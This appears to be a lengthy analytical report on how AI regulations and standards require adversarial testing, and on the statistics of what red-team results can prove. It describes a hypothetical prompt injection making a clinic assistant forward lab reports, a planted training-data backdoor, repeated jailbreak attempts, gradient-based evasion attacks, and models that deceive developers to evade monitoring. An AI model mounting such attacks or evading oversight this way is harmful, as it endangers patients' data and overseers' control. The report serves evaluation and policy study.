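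The laws address catastrophic risk, which New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Illinois definition is nearly identical. A hidden instruction that makes the clinic's assistant forward ten laboratory reports is far below this threshold, and the software company that sells the assistant isn't a frontier developer.

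### Publishing a framework and following it

None of the three laws specifies an adversarial test. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois the framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the measures the developer takes in response, the use of third parties to assess both, and the protection of unreleased model parameters against theft. The developer decides what to say on each topic, so it could address testing by promising either three months of attacks by outside experts or a weekly run of a fixed list of prompts.

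The wording on third parties is especially loose. The framework must describe how the developer handles "using third parties", and each new model's transparency report must summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. Read literally, these requirements would let a developer answer that it used none. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also treats outside assessment in California and New York as a commitment developers define for themselves.

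California's legislators adopted SB 53 after a more demanding bill, SB 1047, failed. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law requires publishing a framework, assessing catastrophic risks and issuing transparency reports. In a committee analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, which would have let an outsider find out if a test was weak. The amendment repealed that version and replaced it with text close to California's.

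The laws still have some force because they make a developer's published promises enforceable. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company could therefore be penalised for publishing a favourable summary of its red-team exercise that left out the successful attacks.

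But this kind of enforcement also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a prosecutor can check a promise of "500 hours of expert jailbreaking before each release" much more easily than a promise of "appropriate adversarial testing". New York's law reduces this problem slightly by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's new AI office can also write rules, including additional requirements to report or publish information, but it is much less clear whether it can prescribe a specific test.

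Developers don't have to report bad test results to the state quickly either. Developers in New York and Illinois must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Testers therefore don't have to file a report each time a test succeeds, but the state learns of such findings mainly through summaries that the company writes. Large developers must send both states these summaries, which cover their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

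### What the Illinois audit adds

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual independent audit as the main difference between Illinois and the other two states. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, though it may require the auditor to read them on the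 developer's premises without taking notes.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and reporting rules, explain material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and describe the audit's methodology. If a developer's framework commits it to testing a fixed list of 300 jailbreak prompts and it tests all 300, the auditor can report full compliance even if a skilled attacker would have quickly defeated the model. The law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests or try new attacks. An auditor might argue that access to the model is "reasonably necessary" to assess the controls, but a developer could plausibly refuse.

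The public will see a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy.

On paper, the accord's auditor has the more ambitious job because it must judge whether the controls work. The Illinois auditor has a legal right to the documents and must sign a report. The accord can't easily replace the state audit. A developer may comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois act only if the state has designated it, and the state may designate only texts whose requirements for incident reporting and independent audits are substantially equivalent to the act's or stricter. The accord's four layers do not include incident reporting to a government.

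### A numerical pass mark in China

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, took effect in November 2025. Providers of public services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The standard is formally a recommended one, but it describes how to carry out that required assessment.

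The tier depends on the service and its audience, and training compute plays no part. The provider, or an outside assessor that it hires, builds three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
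| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third bank is a sensible addition because, without it, a provider could pass the second test with a model that refused nearly everything. Such a model would be of little use, since it wouldn't discuss subjects like history or medicine.

The pass marks are easy to check, but they are weak evidence of resistance to attack. The standard mostly measures responses to questions, and a provider can meet it without searching for the wording that defeats a particular model. Suppose a model refuses exactly 95 per cent of forbidden questions, and a user tries 20 of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden answer is:

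1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Providers also write their own question banks within the required categories, so two services that both score 93 per cent may have faced questions of very different difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues described this comparability problem. The 31 risks include political content, such as incitement to subvert state power, alongside discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and unreliable medical information, so a high score partly measures how well a service follows Chinese censorship rules.

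The standard also requires reviewers to read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96 per cent of which must be acceptable. This check could catch a data set full of abusive content, but it would probably miss the backdoor in the clinic's e-mail archive, because each edited message would look like ordinary correspondence about an appointment.

### South Korea and Australia

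South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines one tier by use and another by training compute. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as healthcare, hiring and credit, must have a risk management plan, human oversight and documentation. Operators of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold set in the implementing decree, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle and maintain a system for responding to safety incidents. The act does not prescribe an attack test or a pass mark. In this respect it is closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems than to its rules for the most capable models, which expressly require adversarial testing.

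Australia has no comparable law in force. Its industry department proposed ten duties for developers and deployers in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). The fourth was to test models and systems before release and monitor them afterwards, but the paper did not specify which tests to use. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, and legislation on AI standards is still a proposal.

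### Technical standards with and without levels

A standard can require testing of systems that no AI law covers. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, applies to all AI systems except those that academics build purely for research, and it has no risk tiers. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but adoption doesn't by itself oblige companies to follow it.

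The standard separates what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do, and only the first is a requirement. On testing, the split looks like this:

| Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|
| Developers test every model, application and system they release, as part of a security assessment | Developers and operators use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Operators test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support | Developers share their findings with operators |
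| Developers and operators re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Developers test again after a major update, as if it were a new model |
| Developers and operators analyse threats and manage security risks | Threat modelling covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning |

For the clinic's assistant in its present role, EN 304 223 requires considerably more than the AI Act does. The software company would have to test the assistant before selling it, and the hospital would have to test it again before connecting it to the mailbox. The second test matters because the hospital decides which passwords and records the assistant can reach, and the company may never see that configuration.

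The standard's requirements leave out much of what determines the quality of a test. A company could comply while using its own staff, skipping the retest after a major update, and choosing which attacks to try. Another clause requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard does not specify an attack success rate or a minimum number of attempts. The same rule covers spam filters and frontier models, so it could hardly set the same numbers for both.

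ETSI relies mainly on records to address data poisoning. It warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and its standard requires them to document where public training data came from and how they used it. If someone later reports that a website served poisoned files, the developer can check whether it used data from that site. Records help trace a known attack, but simulating an attack would be a better way to find out beforehand whether the developer's checks work.

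OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, divides the requirements in its *AI Security Verification Standard* into three levels. The first is a baseline for all systems, the second is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and the third is for systems that must resist sophisticated attackers. An organisation chooses its own level unless a customer or regulator chooses it.

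At the first level in the 2025 drafts, the developer runs a suite of red-team prompts and jailbreak probes on every release. The second level adds an automated evaluator that measures how often the model produces harmful content and flags any worsening beyond a set threshold. The third calls for formal methods, such as mathematical bounds on how far a small change to an input can alter the output. The clinic's assistant handles medical records, so the second level would be the natural choice. Unlike EN 304 223, the levels give a buyer something to put in a contract. The hospital could require level two and ask for the evidence, although the developer would still choose the prompts and the threshold.

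### Developers' own capability thresholds

The leading developers wrote frameworks of this kind before any state required them. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, a higher capability level triggered more tests. The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that a model needs once its abilities pass a threshold.

Anthropic first tested what a model could do. One threshold was whether it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model clearly below that threshold could stay at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed more protection, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a precaution.

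Under ASL-3, deployment red-teaming had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently. The company also expected its ASL-3 security audits to include periodic independent testing by expert red-teamers.

The outcome then depends on how the company interprets "realistic" and "consistently". A jailbreak that works once in 200 attempts might not count as consistent, though an attacker with a script could make 200 attempts in minutes. The red-teaming requirement also covers only catastrophic misuse, so getting a dose recommendation out of the clinic's assistant would not count as a failure, however often it worked.

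These thresholds can change quickly. Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with one that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under the New York law, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. A developer that used a clause like OpenAI's would arguably still be complying with its own framework.

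### The regimes compared

In the table, "own" means that the developer or provider sets the mark for itself.

| Regime | What sets the tier | Adversarial test named | Who tests or checks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Compute | Red-teaming, with results reported | Developer | None |
| US federal framework, 2026 (voluntary) | Advanced models | None; measures hacking ability | Companies may decline to take part | None known |
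| White House accord, 2026 (voluntary) | Frontier models of six signatories | None | Internal team and outside auditor | Own |
| California and New York | Compute and revenue | None | Developer, under its own framework | Own |
| Illinois | Compute and revenue | None | The same, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Own |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Type of public service | Question banks, including questions to refuse | Provider or hired assessor | 90% acceptable; 95% refused; at most 5% wrongly refused |
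| South Korea | Use, or compute | None | Operator | None |
| Australia, 2024 proposal | High-risk use or general-purpose model | None; testing in general | Developer and deployer | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No tiers | Security testing, type left open | Developer and operator | None |
| OWASP, 2025 drafts | Level chosen by the organisation | Jailbreak and red-team prompts from level 1 | Organisation or its assessor | Own |
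| Anthropic, May 2025 policy | Measured capability | Red-teaming of safeguards at ASL-3 | Company, with outside experts on security | "Highly unlikely" to yield dangerous help consistently |

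## What a limited number of attacks can prove

Most of these regimes let the provider decide how many attacks to try. The number matters most when no attack succeeds, because the provider will then want to present the result as evidence that its system is secure.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a tester can repeatedly get the clinic's assistant to forward laboratory reports, the assistant has that weakness however many other attacks fail. A failed attempt shows only that one e-mail didn't work. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) similarly notes that when an attack fails to change an image classifier's prediction, it is usually impossible to tell whether the prediction is robust. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

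Failed attacks still provide some evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a system that fails on 1 per cent of harmful prompts with one that fails on 0.5 per cent. If 520 prompts produce nothing harmful, the odds that the tester has the safer system rise about 14-fold. If the two failure rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result raises the odds only 1.3-fold. Clean tests are therefore good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones, which are a large part of the reason strict tiers exist.

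### The rule of three

Suppose testers send the assistant n hostile e-mails, each with the same probability p of success, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean test, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

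If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the success probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Doctors have long used this rule, called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to remember it when they read of an operation with no complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug developers apply it under regulatory requirements when a trial has shown no case of a particular side effect.

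If 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, about 3,000 of a million similar e-mails from attackers would succeed. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

A tester who wants to rule out a given success rate can turn the formula round, to n ≈ 3/p. Kaur gives the exact test sizes:

| Success rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed | Successes in a million real attempts at that rate |
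|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

A hospital might accept 1 in 1,000 for an assistant that books appointments. The developer of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might want 1 in 100,000 or better. If an expert took a minute to read each answer, 300,000 attempts would take 5,000 hours to review. A stricter tier could also ask for more confidence, and at 99 per cent the number of attempts in the second row rises to about 4,600.

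None of the regimes described so far sets such rates, although the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 would be a natural place for them. Under the AI Act, the software company could choose 1 in 1,000 as its own "probabilistic threshold". It could not show that its system met this threshold by testing it with AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, because a system that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 59 per cent chance of showing no failures.

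The count of successful attacks must also be accurate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects before accepting a count of zero. If the judge in a jailbreak test misses half of the harmful answers, 1,000 attempts with no recorded successes rule out only success rates above 0.6 per cent.

If one of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, the bound rises only from 0.10 to about 0.16 per cent. A single success hardly matters for rude replies, but a developer who has found a working route to weapon instructions has to close it. After the repair, the developer needs fresh attacks to restore the original bound, because rerunning the same 3,000 would test the system on attacks it has now been fitted to.

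### Repeated attempts

Real attackers can keep trying, like the user in the example on China's pass mark who asked 20 forbidden questions. In general, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A report must state k, because the same system scores 1 or 63 per cent depending on its value. If all 1,000 attempts in a test fail, p could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

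The report must also define success over k attempts. Usually an attack counts as successful if one attempt works, but *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if all k attempts work, which measures how reliable the attack is. An attack that works half the time has a success rate over ten attempts of 99.9 per cent on the first definition and 0.1 per cent on the second. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the attempts have to be genuinely different. If a system always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt.

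*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) warns that the formula may not fit requests that differ in difficulty. If the 1 per cent average comes from one request in 100 that always works and 99 that never do, a hundred attempts at each will still succeed for only 1 per cent of the requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, take these differences into account. They make n attempts at each request, estimate how the chances of success vary across requests, and predict the share that N attempts would break:

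S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

S(n) is the share of requests broken within n attempts, and α is smaller when more of the requests are very hard to break. For example, if 100 attempts break 40 per cent of requests and α is 0.3, then 1,000 attempts should break about 70 per cent. The paper's predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

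The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, but better by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that rewrites requests. It led another attack by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses and the other could draw only one. It trailed by 50 points when both could draw five, although Nguyen and colleagues had also simplified its search.

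### When attackers learn

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent, and test prompts often aren't. Many lists contain dozens of variants of a few templates, and if one variant fails, the others probably will too. Kaur suggests a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template, and ρ measures how closely their results agree. If 1,000 prompts include 25 variants of each template and ρ is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 294 independent prompts. The bound then rises from 0.3 per cent to roughly 1 per cent.

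Attackers who learn are a bigger problem, because someone who studies each refusal before writing the next message may have a much better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. A second trial has to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. A week's work by five experts who share their notes would count as one trial, and a single trial with no successful attack is consistent with a success probability of up to 95 per cent.

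Expert campaigns can still be very informative if they usually break weak systems and seldom break acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90 per cent of weak systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If that team cannot break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall to a ninth of their previous value. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If the team instead broke 85 per cent of acceptable systems, being unable to break one would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

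To estimate the first of those percentages, testers need a system they know is weak. The software company could plant a backdoor in a copy of its assistant and see whether the red team finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

Even when attempts are fully independent, a bound from the rule of three holds only for attacks like those tried, so a report has to describe them for the bound to be useful. If 300,000 attack e-mails in plain English all fail, that puts no limit on how often an instruction hidden in an attached image could succeed. Those e-mails would also almost certainly miss the unusual phrase that triggers the backdoor in the clinic's archive, and cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test can find.

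### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failed attacks come closer to working than others, which a count of successes doesn't show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. The researchers measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the harmful output when sent that query. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. The points tend to lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer queries.

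In practice, if the probability is 10^−x, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides x by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast continues:

- riskiest in 10,000: x = 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7, so p ≈ 0.2%
- riskiest in 100,000: x ≈ 2.7 / 1.5 ≈ 1.8, so p ≈ 1.7%

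From a test of 1,000 queries that produced no harmful output, testers could forecast that one of the next 100,000 queries will produce it about once in every 60 tries. The chance of at least one failure during deployment is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the repeated-attempt formula with a separate probability for each query. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce harmful output.

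Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest were off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

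In these experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while popular models answer billions of queries. They also assumed that attackers don't adapt and that later queries resemble the test queries. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

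Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the chance of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the model would take. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original was to give it. This requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester with only a chat window couldn't do it. Such a tester can still ask repeatedly, which can draw harmful answers from a model that at first refuses. The paper also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one request, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19 per cent.

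Real users' prompts have been harder to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to prompts written by real users and labeled "toxic". It forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. The paper explains that a small test may contain no example of a rare, dangerous kind of input, in which case the line describes only the common kinds. Jones and colleagues had generated all the queries about each substance from a single instruction, so their samples were probably more uniform than real traffic. Because the method can underestimate the risk, a low forecast shouldn't count as a pass, though a high one is still a good reason to delay a release.

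### Proof instead of testing

For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including attacks that nobody has thought of. In randomised smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analysed, the system doesn't classify a scan directly. It makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has strength σ and at least a share p_A of noisy copies gets that answer, no change to the scan smaller than R can alter it:

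R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99:

R = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A radius of 1 would let an attacker turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by about 0.03 each.

The proof works because a small change to the scan shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers lies at right angles to that shift. A change of size d then reduces the share of copies with the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above half as long as d is less than R. The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the attacker's methods, so it also holds against adaptive attackers.

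The system still has to estimate p_A by sampling, using the same arithmetic as the rule of three. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, p_A could still be as low as about 1 − 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Cohen and colleagues used 99.9 per cent confidence and 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Here the samples really are independent, because the tester generates the noise. The theorem extends the result from random noise to every small change an attacker could choose.

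Providing the guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the system with the best results at a radius of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but only 49 per cent were both correct and certified at that radius. For a radius of 3, the best system used more noise, and the figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent.

A certificate covers only small changes to the pixels of one image. A patient who rotates the scan or sticks a note over one corner can easily change the pixels by more than the certificate covers, even though the receptionist still reads "routine". The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

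OWASP's third level calls for bounds of this kind, but they suit the clinic's image classifier much better than its assistant. Text consists of separate tokens, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that adding the usual noise to a token has no clear meaning. Distance between texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Adding "not" to an instruction changes four characters and reverses it, while a paraphrase can change almost every word without changing the request.

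SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) credits it with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, but that certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. This may be roughly true of machine-generated gibberish, but a persuasive story can still work with a few typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces the assumption with a weaker one, which allows altered attacks to work occasionally. It treats jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation as a separate threat. Indirect prompt injection doesn't fit the idea of a radius, because the attacker writes the whole e-mail and there is no original to measure from.

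## Experiments on evasion

Without a proof, a tester has to search for the most damaging change to each input within the chosen limit. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under these changes. If a classifier reads 900 of 1,000 ordinary scans correctly, and the search finds changes that make it misread 400 of those 900, its accuracy is 90 per cent and its robust accuracy is 50 per cent.

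Most research allows every pixel in an image to change but limits the size of each change. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, the usual limit is 8/255 of the range from black to white, or about 3 per cent.

### Following the gradient

An attacker who knows the model can calculate its gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error (the loss) grows as that pixel gets brighter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step:

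x' = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss and ε is the maximum change per pixel. Each pixel's value goes up or down by the full ε, whichever increases the loss.

Such small changes work because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight of 0.1 and adds the results, and the attacker moves every feature by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score:

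1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2

If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, moving the score from −1 to +1 raises the probability of "urgent" from 27 to 73 per cent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the score by only √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.06. So a classifier that works well on dusty scans may still be easy to attack, and testing it with random noise is no substitute for testing it with attacks. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a simple linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

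Neural networks are not exactly linear, so several small steps usually do better than one big one. The iterated form, projected gradient descent, is:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xᵢ)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit and may take from ten to several thousand steps.

The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same attack. Developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

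### Defences that fell to better attacks

Many other defences looked strong until researchers tested them with suitable attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from one leading conference, all of which were said to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them obscured the gradient that attackers normally use to search for damaging images, so the usual search failed even though such images still existed. New attacks beat six of the seven completely and one partly.

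Some defences first cleaned each image with a step that has no usable gradient. The attackers ran this step as normal but calculated the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Other defences altered each image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many runs. Six defences kept between 0 and 9 per cent accuracy under attack. The two defences that left the gradient usable both used adversarial training, and kept 47 and 15 per cent.

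Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a search is failing: a single step does better than an iterated attack, an attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails, or random guessing finds damaging images that the gradient search misses. An auditor could check a provider's report for these signs without running a new attack.

Between 2017 and 2020, the share of new defences that their inventors had tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none to nearly all. Yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen recent defences and got past all of them using only known techniques. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an older defence without adapting it to their own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be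 ineffective.

The pattern has continued with a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which scored 62 per cent on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, adapted known attacks to it and reduced its score to 11 per cent. To check the original test, they also retrained the model's last layer so that a damaging image was certain to exist near every input. The original attack found one only 60 per cent of the time. This check is similar to planting a backdoor to see whether a red team finds it, and it takes little enough effort that a standard could require it.

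Attackers make mistakes too. A bug in the first version of that re-test allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, and the defence's inventor found the error. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and having a separate program check them.

Language-model agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, though Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could, because each defence needs its own attack. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents a description and the code of each defence and asked for a working attack. Together, the agents broke 37 per cent of the defences in original research code and 87 per cent of those in simplified teaching versions. The best single model mentioned, Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, broke 30 per cent of the defences in research code, and today's models would probably do considerably better. Strong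 attacks should therefore get cheaper, both for providers testing their systems and for attackers.

### The current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the best results as of July 2026:

| Image collection | Limit per pixel | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
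| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

So an attacker with full knowledge can still defeat the best model on about a quarter of the easiest collection.

All three records come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which damped small variations in the internal signals of models that had already had adversarial training. The previous CIFAR-10 record was 73.71 per cent. The newest leaderboard entry Bunzel found also dates from 2024, so the 2025 and 2026 work here has improved measurement more than scores.

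Robust models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 record holder is 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, and the average loss across all 98 models in that ranking is 12 points. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, although a buyer would surely want it. Measured robustness also depends on the kind of change the test permits, since a model trained to resist many tiny changes may do badly against a few larger ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models and found an average gap of 23.5 points when it counted the worst result over several kinds of permitted change.

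Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of models of different sizes and predicted a ceiling of about 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. In a small trial, people also scored about 90 per cent on the attacked images, because the attack had sometimes changed the picture so much that, for example, a horse no longer looked like a horse. A pass mark of 100 per cent would therefore make no sense. With existing methods, reaching the human level would take roughly 10^30 operations, 100,000 times the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

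The leaderboard scores are best read as upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks for this reason, but its operators point out that such attacks cannot be standardised. This is a problem for regulators, because a fixed test gives comparable scores but may give 62 per cent to a defence, like the one Zhang and colleagues re-tested, that should score 11.

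### Cameras, files and Go boards

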